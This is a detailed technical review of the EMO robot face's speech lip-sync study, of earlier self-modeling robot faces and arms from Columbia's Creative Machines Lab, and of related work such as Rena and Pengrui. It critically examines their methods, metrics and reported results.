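Because the FAT never receives sound, a new language affects it only if the target video contains new mouth shapes or faster changes between them. The results suggest that EMO could copy most of the shapes Wav2Lip drew for these eleven sentences. This is plausible because languages share many lip shapes even when their sounds differ.

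A low error does not show that the lip movements were right for the language. If Wav2Lip, which was trained on British television, gave French or Arabic speech English mouth shapes, EMO would copy the mistake and still have a low error. The survey used only English clips, and the study reports no judgments by speakers of the other ten languages. Nobody measured how convincing the robot was in those languages, although Nautilus wrote that it could "convincingly utter 10 different languages".

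EMO may have trouble with the Mandarin vowel *ü*, which Li and colleagues class as a pursed-lip shape, and with similar vowels in French and German. Lipson says puckering is one of the two things EMO had difficulty with.

### Trouble with *b* and *w*

Hu and colleagues write in their paper that the robot "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape" for the *m* in "grandma" and the *b* in "blue". But in Columbia Engineering's release of the same day, Lipson singled out *b* and *w* as difficult.

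The paper's examples are single words, shown in pictures and a video. A robot that seals its lips for "blue" may still fail to do so in the middle of a fast sentence. Li and colleagues note that the opening consonant usually takes up less than 20% of a Mandarin syllable, which can leave motors too little time to finish closing the lips. In a 0.2-second syllable, 20% is 40 milliseconds, barely more than one video frame.

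The word list tests *b* better than *w*. Hu and colleagues describe 26 words in six groups, and 18 of them contain a *b*, *p* or *m*, but only "between" contains a *w*. The researchers also say that words such as "cat" test brief lip closure because they end in a plosive, a sound that stops the air and releases it in a burst. But the tongue stops the air for the *t* in "cat", and the lips stay open.

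The study's numbers don't show whether EMO's lips close when they should. An average over hundreds of frames can stay low even when a few closures fail, especially if the encoder barely registers a narrow gap. A simple, direct test would be to count how often the lips touch in the recordings when the sound requires it, as Strathearn and Ma counted matching lip positions for Euclid. The study reports no such count, so EMO's success rate for *b* is unknown.

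Lipson expects these sounds to improve "with time and practice", but practice won't help if the mechanism is what keeps the lips apart.

### Lip movement before the sound

Hu and colleagues still want to improve, among other things, the lip movement that people make 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound. The latent error can't show how serious this problem is, because it compares the robot's lips with Wav2Lip's synthesized video instead of a human speaker's lips. If the synthesized lips start late, the robot's lips start late with them and the two still match. Shifting EMO's performance by only 33 milliseconds made the error about four times as large, so a delay of 80 milliseconds should stand out if the comparison were with a human speaker.

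The paper doesn't explain how the team lined up the two videos before comparing them. If they shifted one in time to get the best match, the score would not reflect a constant delay between the robot's lips and the speaker.

EMO's evaluation also doesn't show whether its lips move correctly at the end of a phrase. Li and colleagues found that human lips often keep moving briefly after the sound stops, but their own robot's movement, which depended on the energy of the audio, ended too early. Comparing EMO with filmed speakers, as they did with their robot, would show whether it has the same fault.

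### A test on another robot

The closest thing to an independent replication came in November 2026, when Fu and colleagues rebuilt EMO's method and three of its baselines on their own robot. They compared these with their new method, ROSE, on two spoken clips and one sung clip. Viewers also rated the lip sync from 1 to 5.

| Method | Latent error | Lip-sync rating |
|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 0.015–0.017 | 3.78 |
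| EMO's method | 0.017–0.020 | 3.40 |
| Landmark matching | 0.40–0.45 | 2.05 |
| Random selection | 0.60–0.62 | 1.38 |
| Loudness-driven jaw | 0.69–0.90 | 1.69 |

EMO's method also beat the three simple baselines by a wide margin on a face that moves largely by cables, so its advantage doesn't depend on EMO's particular linkages. The sung clip had an error of 0.0195, between those of the two spoken clips. The Columbia study includes a video of EMO singing but no measurement of it.

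The ratings measure how good viewers thought each method was, whereas the Columbia survey only asked people to choose between rival methods. EMO's method scored 3.40 for lip sync, a little above the middle of the scale, and 2.98 for realism, almost exactly the middle. Viewers thought it was much better than the simple methods but still some way from good.

These viewers preferred landmark matching to the loudness-driven jaw, the reverse of the Columbia result. Fu and colleagues don't say how many people took part, so the difference may be due to chance, or landmark matching may have looked steadier on their robot. The viewers rated the jaw above random selection, a second case in which the score and the viewers ranked weak methods differently.

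The test used only three clips from one actor, totaling 12 seconds, and two of them had the same words. Fu and colleagues also had an interest in seeing their own method win, and a rival's version of a system may be less well tuned than the original.

Repeating the Columbia tests on EMO itself would be harder. Hu and colleagues have released their code and a trained model, but their data page doesn't list the recordings of the physical robot that people judged, or a file of the judges' individual answers.

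## Earlier robot faces that learned from their own image

The Creative Machines Lab had trained two robot faces on images of themselves before EMO learned to speak. In 2021, Eva 2.0 learned to copy people's expressions, and in 2024, an earlier version of EMO learned to smile at the same time as the person facing it. Both made random movements in front of a camera and used an inverse model, as the 2026 system does. The three systems differ mainly in how they represent the face the robot should make.

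The first Eva was an open-source silicone head that weighed 3 kg and cost about $900. Its facial "muscles" could move the skin by up to 15 mm, according to NDTV. For Eva 2.0, Chen and colleagues kept the regions where the muscles pull on the skin and redesigned the skull to give them more room. Ten motors pull nylon cords, which run through plastic tubes to pieces of fabric on the inside of the silicone. Two more motors help open the jaw by up to 20 degrees.

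### Eva 2.0 and the picture in the middle

Eva 2.0 had to look at a person and make the same expression. Babbling alone can't teach this, because it only produces pairs of Eva's own face and Eva's own commands. Nobody had a recording that matched a human smile to the right motor positions, and making one by hand would have taken a lot of trial and error. Chen and colleagues got around this by putting a picture of Eva between the person and the motors:

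1. A program called OpenPose marks 53 landmarks on the person's face.
2. The software rescales the landmarks to fit Eva's face.
3. One network draws Eva's face with its landmarks in those positions.
4. Another network works out which motor positions would produce the drawn face.

At each of the 16,000 babbling steps, the computer stored the command, the picture and the landmarks that OpenPose found on the robot. The landmarks and pictures trained the drawing network, and the pictures and commands trained the inverse network. The camera facing the robot was no longer needed after that.

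The rescaling treats each landmark coordinate separately:

L_R = (L_H − H_min)(R_max − R_min)/(H_max − H_min) + R_min

L_H is the coordinate on the person's face, and H_min and H_max are its lowest and highest values in a sample of pictures. R_min and R_max are the same limits for the robot. Suppose a person's mouth corner moves between 200 and 240 pixels and Eva's between 150 and 170. If the person's corner is at 230, three quarters of the way along, Eva's should go to 165, which is also three quarters of the way. The formula works well only if the sample covers the person's full range of movement. If the sample contains no broad smile, a slight one will count as the person's maximum, and Eva will respond to it with its broadest smile.

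The network draws the face from a grid the size of the picture, with a 1 at each landmark and a 0 everywhere else. A second grid gives OpenPose's confidence score for each landmark. The network also gets a photograph of Eva at rest, so it only has to learn what changes when the landmarks move.

The inverse network gives a probability to each of five positions (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for each of the ten motors, 50 numbers in all, and the software picks the most probable position for each motor. Chen and colleagues chose fixed positions instead of calculated angles because a motor had to turn by a certain amount before the skin moved clearly and steadily.

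This choice also reduces the averaging problem in inverse models. If the same face appears in the recordings with a motor at 0.25 half the time and at 0.75 the other half, a network that averages will return 0.5. A classifier can give each position a probability of one half and pick one. But because it predicts each motor's position separately, it could still combine positions from different solutions.

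### How often Eva chose the right positions

Chen and colleagues held back 1,000 of the babbling steps for testing. The table shows how often each method recovered the position the computer had sent, and each method's "command distance" (lower is better).

| Method | Correct positions | Command distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse network, given a real picture | 75.9% | 0.53 |
| Full system, given landmarks | 54.6% | 0.83 |
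| Full system, inverse network trained for only 100 iterations | 53.5% | 0.98 |
| One network, straight from landmarks to motors | 52.8% | 1.03 |
| Recorded face with the closest landmarks | 49.3% | 0.98 |
| Drawn face, then the closest recorded face | 45.7% | 1.06 |
| Full system, untrained inverse network | 30.3% | 1.39 |

The inverse network was right about three quarters of the time with real pictures of Eva but only a little more than half the time with pictures made by the drawing network. Most of the drop in accuracy must have come from the drawings, because the inverse network was the same in both cases. The drawing network beat a weak baseline, a real picture of Eva chosen at random. Its landmark error was 0.46, compared with 0.84 for the baseline, and its pixel error was about half the baseline's.

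The intermediate picture hardly improved the percentages, with the full system scoring less than two points better than a single network that went straight from landmarks to motors. The full system had a clearer advantage in command distance, at 0.83 against 1.03. Chen and colleagues don't define this measure, but unlike the percentages, it presumably counts a motor that is one position off as a smaller error than one that is four positions off. If so, the full system made about as many mistakes as the direct one, but smaller ones.

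Random guessing among five positions should be right 20% of the time, a figure Chen and colleagues also give, but the untrained network was right 30% of the time. They don't explain the difference, so I wouldn't give much weight to a gap of one or two percentage points.

Even at 76% accuracy per motor, most faces have at least one motor in the wrong position. If the errors were independent, all ten motors would be right about 6% of the time with real pictures (0.759¹⁰) and about 0.2% in the full system. This matters less than it seems, because a viewer may not notice a cheek that is one position off.

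For human faces there is no correct command to check against. Chen and colleagues instead took 380 frames of strong expressions from a research database and online videos, had Eva copy them, and compared the landmarks on Eva's face with the person's rescaled landmarks. Eva matched them more closely than a random baseline did. The researchers did not ask viewers whether the expressions looked right. Some of the videos came from YouTube, which makes them another possible source of the "hours of YouTube videos" in the 2026 press release, although in 2021 they were used only for testing.

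Eva could react to a new expression within 0.18 seconds, which is quick for a system that runs two networks and sends its commands over WiFi. But it still moved only after the person did.

### The 2024 version of EMO

When Columbia presented the first EMO, Evarts wrote that a smile that follows a moment later can look insincere. The lab addressed this by having the robot predict the smile. *Human-robot facial coexpression* describes a robot that learned to recognize a coming smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiled. That is more than four times as long as a delay like Eva's, which leaves the motors time to move the skin.

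The robot uses two separate networks, a predictor and an inverse model. The predictor, trained on videos of people, uses the small changes that come before an expression to predict the landmarks of the face the person is about to make. The example input on the study's data page, *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression*, has nine successive frames with 113 landmarks each, or 2,034 numbers at two coordinates per landmark. The inverse model then turns the predicted landmarks into motor commands.

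The inverse model learned from babbling filmed with the same model of camera used for Eva 2.0. The camera can measure depth, but the team recorded ordinary color pictures and cropped them to 480 by 320 pixels, as they had for Eva.

During the babbling, both sides of the face always made the same movement. The team thought symmetrical expressions would cover most situations and allow a smaller model. A face with ten motors on each side and five positions per motor, for example, would have 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, but only 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, if both sides moved together. Because the movements were symmetrical, the network has no examples of a smirk or a single raised eyebrow.

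Science News reported that the predictor learned from nearly 800 videos. In thousands of tests on hundreds of other videos, EMO predicted the right expression and made it in sync with the person more than 70% of the time. This figure doesn't separate the smiles EMO missed from those it made by mistake. Mistaken smiles are probably worse, because a robot that smiles at someone who is about to frown could be quite unpleasant, whereas one that fails to smile is only dull.

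The team also tried to avoid the uncanny valley by giving EMO blue skin to make it look less human. Hu told the magazine that people could then think of it "as a new species" instead of looking for ways it differed from a person.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

| | Eva 2.0 (2021) | EMO (2024) | EMO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy an expression | Smile with a person | Speak |
| Target | Drawing of Eva's face | Predicted landmarks | Synthesized video of EMO's face |
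| Input to the inverse model | One picture | Landmarks | Two latent vectors and two past commands |
| Output | One of five positions per motor | Motor commands | Two successive commands |
| What moves the skin | Nylon cords | Probably linkages | Linkages |

The 2024 inverse model maps landmarks directly to motor commands, without first generating an image of the robot's face. This approach had done slightly worse in the Eva tests. In 2026 the lab brought the image step back, using Wav2Lip for speech as it had used the drawing network for expressions. Wav2Lip produces an image of the robot's own face in the desired shape, and an inverse model reproduces it.

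Eva 2.0 and the first EMO had to transfer an expression from a person's face to a robot's, so they used landmarks, which can describe both. The lab could give up landmarks once the target pictures showed EMO itself, because the software could then compare whole pictures. The Eva results also show that an inverse network trained on real pictures can perform worse when given artificial ones. For the 2026 system, Hu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on both kinds, which may have prevented a similar loss, though they don't report results for a version without this step.

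An expression can be a single pose, but speech can't, so the inverse model also had to learn sequences. The lab's 2024 predictor had already used sequences, but those described the person's face, whereas the 2026 sequences describe the robot's movement. Hu and colleagues say this made speech considerably smoother than in their previous work.

The change from cables to linkages is harder to date. When Hu and colleagues criticize cable-driven faces, they cite the two Evas but not the 2024 EMO, and the 2024 EMO already had magnets in its skin. Both facts suggest, but don't prove, that it also had linkages. The Pengrui paper lists the 2024 EMO among faces with rigid mechanisms, but it mistakenly includes Eva 2.0 as well.

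Some cables can push as well as pull. *Driving Animatronic Robot Facial Expression From Speech* (Li, Li and Liu, 2024) describes a baby-faced robot whose motors push or pull 1.5 mm steel cables through tubes with the same inner diameter. A steel cable in such a tight tube has no room to buckle, so it can pass on a push, which Eva's nylon cords couldn't do.

### Rena and the case against random faces

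Rena, which Zhu and colleagues presented in October 2025, has 25 degrees of freedom and 12 servo motors around the mouth. Like Eva, it learned from pictures of itself, but its random movements had to obey hand-written rules about which parts of the face may move together. It also replaces landmarks with blendshapes. A blendshape is a standard change to a neutral face, such as an open jaw or a raised brow, and a weight says how much of it is present:

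S = S₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₅₂S₅₂

S₀ is the neutral face, S₁ to S₅₂ are the changes, and S is the resulting face. A half-open mouth with a faint smile might have a weight of 0.5 for the jaw, 0.2 for the smile and 0 for nearly everything else. The program MediaPipe estimates the 52 weights from a picture, and a network converts them into servo commands in about 0.02 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues built their network from a recent design called the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). On 1,000 pictures of Rena that weren't used in training, its average error was 4.4% of a servo's range. An ordinary network given the same blendshape weights had an error of 5%, and one given landmarks had an error of 17%. Using blendshape weights instead of landmarks therefore reduced the error far more than using a KAN instead of an ordinary network. In another of their tests, an ordinary network with the same attention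 step, which lets it weight some inputs more than others, did slightly better than the KAN version.

Zhu and colleagues object that training on random expressions, as Eva 2.0 did, "inevitably leads to the uncanny valley effect". I don't think this follows. An inverse model takes a target face and returns the command for making it. Even if it was trained on thousands of grimaces, it should produce one only if the target is a grimace or if it makes a large error. Random faces waste recording time, and they may leave too few examples of the expressions that people want, which would make large errors more likely. This inefficiency is a good reason for Rena's rules.

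The natural test would be to record 9,000 random faces and 9,000 rule-bound ones on the same robot, train the same network on each set, and ask people which expressions look eerie. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test. They compare Rena with Eva in a table that gives image and landmark distances of 2.96 and 0.074 for Rena, 3.47 and 0.46 for Eva's method, and 6.47 and 0.84 for random selection. The figures for Eva's method and random selection are identical to those that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for Eva's drawing network, so they come from a different robot, different pictures and a different set of landmarks. The printed formula for image distance also measures similarity and can't exceed 1, so it can't have directly produced any of the three image distances. For these reasons, the table isn't reliable evidence of which method is better.

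Rena's evaluation measured smoothness, which EMO's did not. While the robot followed a live performer at 30 frames per second, the software checked how often a servo's movement changed abruptly from one frame to the next. Rena scored 92.7, compared with 83.3 to 87.6 for three older methods. Even so, Zhu and colleagues say the robot handles sudden changes of expression poorly because its network uses only the current frame. The 2026 EMO's sequences are supposed to fix this weakness.

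### Pengrui and the shape of the face

Pengrui, from March 2026, still learns from random commands. Chen and colleagues, a different group from Eva's, have two other complaints about earlier faces.

One problem with landmarks is that they combine a person's expression with the shape of the face. In the paper's example, landmarks differ more between a happy narrow face and a happy broad face than between happy and angry expressions on the same broad face. A robot that copies landmarks could therefore treat a broad face as a different expression. Eva's rescaling corrects for some of this, but only after the software has processed a range of the person's expressions.

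Chen and colleagues trained a network to describe the face in a photograph with three sets of numbers, for expression, face shape and head position. FLAME, a statistical model of the human head, builds a 3D face from these numbers. Training reduces the difference between the landmarks on the 3D face and those in the photograph. Nobody has to label the photographs, which came from a collection covering more than 8,000 people. After training, the robot uses only the expression numbers.

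The researchers tested this by measuring how much the description varies between people showing the same emotion. For surprise, the variation fell from 8.1 with landmarks to 4.4, and for disgust from 10.2 to 4.6. For sadness it barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.3. They think people differ more in how they look sad than in how they look surprised.

They also object to training a robot by reducing the error in its motor commands, as they say the 2024 EMO did, because a small command error doesn't guarantee a similar expression. The training score for Pengrui's inverse network therefore gives equal weight to the error in the commands and the error in the expression that a second network predicts from them. The same criticism applies to the 2026 EMO.

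Pengrui's results are inconclusive because Chen and colleagues report only command errors for the finished system. The mean squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.101 for a method that looks up the most similar recorded expression. They don't report how the network performs without the expression part of the score, and they haven't yet asked viewers to judge the faces.

Pengrui's error, expressed the same way as Rena's 4.4%, is about 20% of an actuator's range (the square root of 0.042). Rena's lower error doesn't necessarily make it the more accurate robot. Its rules tie many servos together and allow only a few mouth movements, so there are far fewer commands to tell apart, and its test pictures follow the same rules. Pengrui's network may also be allowed a larger command error when the expected expression is right.

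Chen and colleagues raise one problem with babbling itself, that the recordings go out of date as the silicone and actuators wear. More random data at the start wouldn't help, and neither would Rena's rules.

### A face that doesn't need babbling

Researchers outside Columbia are also relying less on facial landmarks. Rena uses blendshapes, and Pengrui uses expression numbers. Zhang and colleagues generate blendshapes from the voices of two people in conversation, then convert the blendshapes into motor commands one region of the face at a time.

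The baby-faced robot also uses blendshapes, but Li and colleagues didn't use babbling. They decided which blendshapes the face should make, then built a simulator and a matching mechanism with 21 control points and 31 servo motors. A network trained on 3D recordings of people talking turns speech into blendshape weights, and the simulator calculates the motor commands 25 times a second. The network can generate more than 4,000 frames per second on a fast graphics card, so the motors limit the robot's speed.

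In this approach, designers supply the model of the face. An engineer can change a blendshape weight and know what should happen, and the same speech network can drive a different face without retraining. Zhu and colleagues object that the step from digital face to robot still relies on programmed patterns. The accuracy of that step also depends on how closely the simulated skin matches the real silicone, whereas Eva and EMO learned how their real skin moves from pictures of themselves.

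## Robots that learned models of their whole bodies, 2006 to 2026

Hod Lipson was working on self-models 15 years before Eva 2.0 first copied a smile. The earlier robots walked or reached for things instead of making faces, and most used forward models, which predict what a command will do.

### A walking robot with two tilt sensors

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson, all then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fit together. It had eight motorized joints. The software allowed for any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees. It chose between them without pictures, using only how far the body tilted, in two directions, after each movement. Sensors in the joints only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles.

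The robot and its software went through a cycle 16 times:

1. The robot makes a movement and records the tilt.
2. The software builds 15 candidate models of the body, each a small physics simulation, and adjusts them to reproduce all the tilts recorded so far.
3. It searches for a movement on which the candidates disagree as much as possible, and the robot makes that movement next.

Suppose three candidate models predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees for one movement, and 2, 14 and 25 degrees for another (the numbers are invented). Making the first movement would show almost nothing about which model is right, while the result of the second would be strong evidence against at least two of them.

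The purpose was to reduce the number of physical movements the robot needed. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trials to recover from damage, and that a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff in the process. This robot needed 16 physical trials, although the computer ran about 250,000 simulations to make use of them.

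The team ran 30 experiments with each of three methods, then removed the lower part of one leg and ran 90 more.

| | All movements random, modeling afterwards | Random movements alternating with modeling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Error in length of the broken leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

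Chance could explain the difference in the first row, but not the differences in the other two. The best method still got the layout wrong more than half the time. The damage test was easier than the first test, because the software began with the best model from the earlier experiments and could change only the sizes of the limbs. Even then, the average error of 2.2 cm was more than a fifth of the broken leg's 9.7 cm length.

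The robot also had no way to compare its model with its real body. The team used agreement among the candidate models as a sign of accuracy, but disagreement correlated only moderately with actual error (0.425). Still, before the damage, the 30 gaits that the software designed with the chosen model consistently moved the real robot forward, though not by exactly the predicted distances. After the damage, a corrected model produced a new gait that kept the robot moving.

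### An arm that predicted the position of its hand

By 2019 Lipson was at Columbia, where he and Robert Kwiatkowski replaced the physics simulations with a neural network. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes an arm with four degrees of freedom that moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. The arm was a WidowX, a standard commercial model (Discover, *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn*). After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm.

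That is a large error for a robot that has to pick things up. The arm completed a pick-and-place task in 44% of attempts when it relied on the model alone, and in every attempt when it could correct its position between steps. Feedback can therefore make up for a rather poor model, but EMO gets no feedback while it speaks.

To simulate damage, Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced a part of the arm with a 3D-printed one that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed its tasks with "little loss of performance", according to Evarts, who gives no figure for this test.

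A robot can also learn a task directly by trial and error, without a model of itself. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, measured how much a self-model improves on direct learning. The benefit rose with the robot's number of degrees of freedom, and a fitted trend accounted for 90% of the variation between robots (R² = 0.90). By that measure, a self-model is more promising for a ten-motor mouth than for a four-joint arm. But the study compared self-models only with direct learning, and an engineer who knows a simple arm's dimensions has a better alternative than direct learning.

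### A model of the whole arm

A robot in a crowded space needs to know where its whole arm will be, because its elbow might hit something even if its hand doesn't. Boyuan Chen, who also led the work on Eva 2.0, wanted a model of the arm's entire shape in any pose. Chen and colleagues put a WidowX 200 arm among five depth cameras, one on each side and one above. Each camera measured the distance to every point in its picture. Software combined the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface and stored it with the joint angles. The team recorded 7,888 random poses on the real arm and 10,000 in simulation.

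The network takes the three coordinates of a point in space and the arm's four joint angles, and returns the point's signed distance from the arm's surface. The distance is zero on the surface and has opposite signs inside and outside the arm, so the software can test whether the arm would occupy a given point in a pose it has never tried.

The cameras record only points on the surface, so nobody could give the network the correct distance for the rest of the space. Its training score instead favors outputs that behave like distances:

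- At a recorded surface point, the output should be zero, and it should change fastest at right angles to the surface.
- At other points, the output should not be close to zero. The penalty is exp(−α|H|), where H is the output and α a constant. It is 1 when H is 0 and shrinks as H moves away from 0.
- Everywhere, a step of 1 cm in the direction of fastest increase should raise the output by 1 cm.

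To touch a ball, the software takes points on the ball's surface and adjusts the joint angles until the network's outputs at those points are as close to zero as possible. The network does not change during this search, which took about 2.9 seconds. To avoid an obstacle, the software tests points on the obstacle in the same way and rejects any pose in which the arm would touch them.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm block in the way. The planner found 95 paths that the model predicted to be safe, and 92 of them were safe. The reported success rate of 96.8% leaves out the five tasks for which the planner found no path.

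Learning the whole shape also made it easier to predict the hand's position. The team reused the part of the network that handles joint angles and trained two new layers to locate the hand, with an error of about 0.5 cm. The same network trained from scratch had an error of 1.3 cm.

Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) says the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace and the robot finished learning after about three hours. The three-hour figure doesn't match the paper. Each real pose took around 8 seconds to record, so 7,888 poses would take about 17.5 hours, and training took roughly another day. Three hours is closer to the time needed for the 10,000 simulated poses, which took just under a second each.

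### How the arm diagnosed its own damage

The 2022 arm could also help identify what had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues unplugged the cable to one motor, so its joint stayed at 90 degrees. In a separate test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm.

In both cases, the model's predictions stopped matching the camera data, which showed that something had changed. The software then searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's observed shape and compared them with the commanded angles. With the dead motor, the search returned about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command. With the stick, the angles agreed with the commands, so the motors were working and the arm's shape must have changed.

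Fifty new poses were enough to update the model. At 8 seconds each, they would take about seven minutes to record, and retraining took another eight. This is useful for a repair crew, but the software had only two possible explanations to choose from, and Chen and colleagues left combined faults for future research.

### One ordinary camera

Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment for a small arm, and the lab had already tried to use less. *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (2023) describes a self-model learned from a single camera view without depth measurements. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), Hu, Lin and Lipson did the same for a pair of four-joint arms and also tested recovery from damage. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in February 2025, and the 2026 EMO paper cites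 it.

One camera is enough because the arm can turn in front of it. If the arm's base turns 90 degrees to the left, the camera gets the same view of the arm as if it had moved 90 degrees to the right around a stationary one. The software builds this into the model by undoing the rotation of the first two joints:

X′ = T⁻¹X

X is a point in the room, T is the combined rotation of the two joints, and X′ is the point's position relative to the part of the arm beyond those joints. So the network only has to learn how the other two joints move the arm.

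It learns this from silhouettes. For each pixel, the software draws a line from the camera into the room and picks 64 points along it. At each point, the network estimates a density, which is close to 1 where the arm is, and a visibility, which is close to 1 where nothing blocks the camera's view. The pixel's value is the sum of density × visibility along the line. With only four points, the densities might be 0, 1, 1 and 0 and the visibilities 1, 1, 0 and 0. The sum is 1, so the network predicts that the pixel shows the arm. Training compares the predicted silhouette with the real one.

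Each arm's joints moved in steps of 9 degrees, giving 21 positions per joint and 21⁴, or about 194,000, possible poses. The team used 12,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, 2,000 of them for testing, so the model had to infer most of the poses. The model takes up 333 kilobytes, less than a third of the 2022 model's 1.1 megabytes.

The paper's abstract overstates when it says the method needs no "kinematic priors", meaning advance knowledge of how the robot's joints move. The formula for X′ contains the exact rotations of the first two joints, sensors measured every joint angle to within half a degree, and the software used the camera's known position. The team also painted the arms black and blue and filmed them against a plain background. The setup still required much less equipment than five depth cameras.

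Using the finished model, one arm followed a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles whose positions were given in advance. If several poses put the hand in the right place, the software picked the one that needed the least movement from the last pose. EMO's facial action transformer gets its past commands for a similar reason. For the damage test, the team replaced a straight link with a bent one and retrained the model on 10 to 10,000 new pictures. Its predictions then matched the arm again. The team judged the result by the silhouettes because they had no independent measurement of the arm's 3D shape.

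The lab was comparing cameras to mirrors before EMO. In this study, Hu, Lin and Lipson illustrate their idea with a drawing of a robot looking into a mirror, but the real arm faced a camera one metre away. The 2022 release compares the five-camera arm to an infant in "a hall of mirrors".

### A camera on the robot

The other 2025 study that the EMO paper cites, *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, uses no outside camera. Hu, Chen and Lipson put one camera on a four-legged robot with 12 motors and pointed it at the ground. The legs hardly need to be in view, because the ground's apparent movement shows how the body is moving.

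The network takes five successive grayscale images and a proposed command for the 12 motors. It predicts how far the body will move along each of three axes and rotate around them. To make the robot walk forward, the software feeds in 100 possible commands at once and chooses the one with the best predicted result, about five times a second.

The robot's network learned in a simulator that people had built from the design file of the robot's main body and the measured masses of its parts, with timing adjusted to match the real motors. Training took 100,000 simulated steps on each of four ground textures. Hu, Chen and Lipson say the robot needs no prior knowledge of its shape, and its network does start without a description of the body. However, the training data came from an engineer's model, which is partly why the robot could work with a single sensor.

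For the damage test, the team fitted the real robot with a leg missing half of its last segment, and the robot veered to the right when it tried to walk straight. A separate network estimated the body's actual movement from the pictures, and the mismatch with the predicted movement revealed the fault. The robot then made random movements for about 30 minutes, or 7,000 steps, retrained its model and walked forward again.

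### Why EMO has a different kind of model

A forward model can be used for tasks it wasn't trained for. The 2022 arm's model learned only from random movements, but it later helped the arm touch balls, avoid a block and diagnose a dead motor. Each new task required a new search, in which the model predicted the result of each candidate movement.

EMO's inverse model only returns motor commands for a desired facial expression. It can't predict what a command will do to the skin, so the lab couldn't use it to test a movement in advance.

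An inverse model's advantage is speed. The 2022 arm took about 2.9 seconds to find one pose, or almost 90 frames of video at 30 frames per second. EMO needs a new lip shape for every frame, and a network that converts a picture directly into a command can supply it without a search. A faster search might also work for a face. The legged robot's method already compares 100 commands in a fifth of a second, but that is still six frames.

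| Robot | Degrees of freedom | Learned from | What the model gives | Damage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robot (2006) | 8 | 16 movements, two tilt sensors | Body structure, used to predict movement | Part of a leg missing |
| Arm (2019) | 4 | About 1,000 random trajectories | Position of the hand | Deformed part |
| Arm with five cameras (2022) | 4 | 7,888 real poses, depth cameras | Distance of any point from the arm | Dead motor, added stick |
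| Arm with one camera (2025) | 4 | 12,000 pictures, joint sensors | Space the arm fills | Bent link |
| Legged robot with its own camera (2025) | 12 | 400,000 simulated steps | Next movement of the body | Broken leg |
| EMO (2026) | 10 in the mouth | 20,000 pictures and their commands | Motor commands for a wanted face | None reported |

The last column shows the largest difference in how the lab has used these models. A forward model is well suited to finding damage because its predictions can be checked against sensor readings. An inverse model makes no such predictions, but it could still help in the way the 2022 arm's search did. Someone could film EMO's face, give the picture to the inverse model and compare its command with the one the computer had sent. If the computer had sent 0.9 to the jaw and the model kept returning 0.6, the jaw would probably be closing less than it should.

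This test would work better with a model like Eva 2.0's, which takes only a picture as input. EMO's model also receives the two previous commands and might partly repeat them, which would hide the fault. The EMO study doesn't report such a test.

A damaged robot can also recover by adjusting its behavior directly, without updating a model of its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares the two approaches. Direct adjustment often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the intact one. Self-modeling can handle larger changes and lets engineers keep their usual control software, but it can require a lot of data. If one of EMO's linkages wore loose, a small direct correction might be enough.

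In all the lab's damage tests, the researchers chose the fault themselves and made it fairly large. None of the tests shows whether a robot would detect slow wear, which is the more likely problem for a silicone face.

### Noise and cluttered backgrounds

A model that learns from pictures also depends on their quality. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) reran the single-camera method with the lab's published code and data, and then on an arm they had 3D-printed. They reproduced the original results with clean pictures, but the error rose three- to fivefold when they added blur, random black and white pixels or graininess.

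The method's error on cleaned-up pictures was a little over 0.006, compared with 0.010 for looking up the recorded pose with the most similar joint angles. If the error without noise was also about 0.006, a threefold rise would bring it to 0.018, so the learned model would do worse than the lookup on noisy pictures. Standard filters, one for each kind of noise, restored most of the accuracy.

The original method had a more basic problem with cluttered backgrounds. It finds the arm by its color, so in front of leaves or lab equipment it labeled other objects as parts of the arm. Rezvani and colleagues measured the overlap between the detected silhouette and the true one, where 1 is perfect. In the lab scene, the color method scored 0.25 and a network trained to recognize the robot scored 0.67.

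EMO is less vulnerable to these problems than a robot that has to watch itself while it works, because the lab can record its face under good lighting against a fixed background, and it doesn't need a camera to move its lips during speech. But the lab would have to recreate the same conditions for any later recording, including one made to check for wear.

### Newer ways to represent a body

Hu, Yu and Tan, researchers outside Columbia, built a robot self-model from ordinary pictures. In *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (2024), they object that the five-camera method needs depth cameras and can't locate a particular link of the arm. Their method uses Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many thousands of small, soft-edged colored ellipsoids. The software groups the ellipsoids into "bones", and a network predicts from the joint angles how each bone moves. The model can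 draw the robot in color from any side and track each link separately. The method needs pictures from many angles, and training took 600,000 steps.

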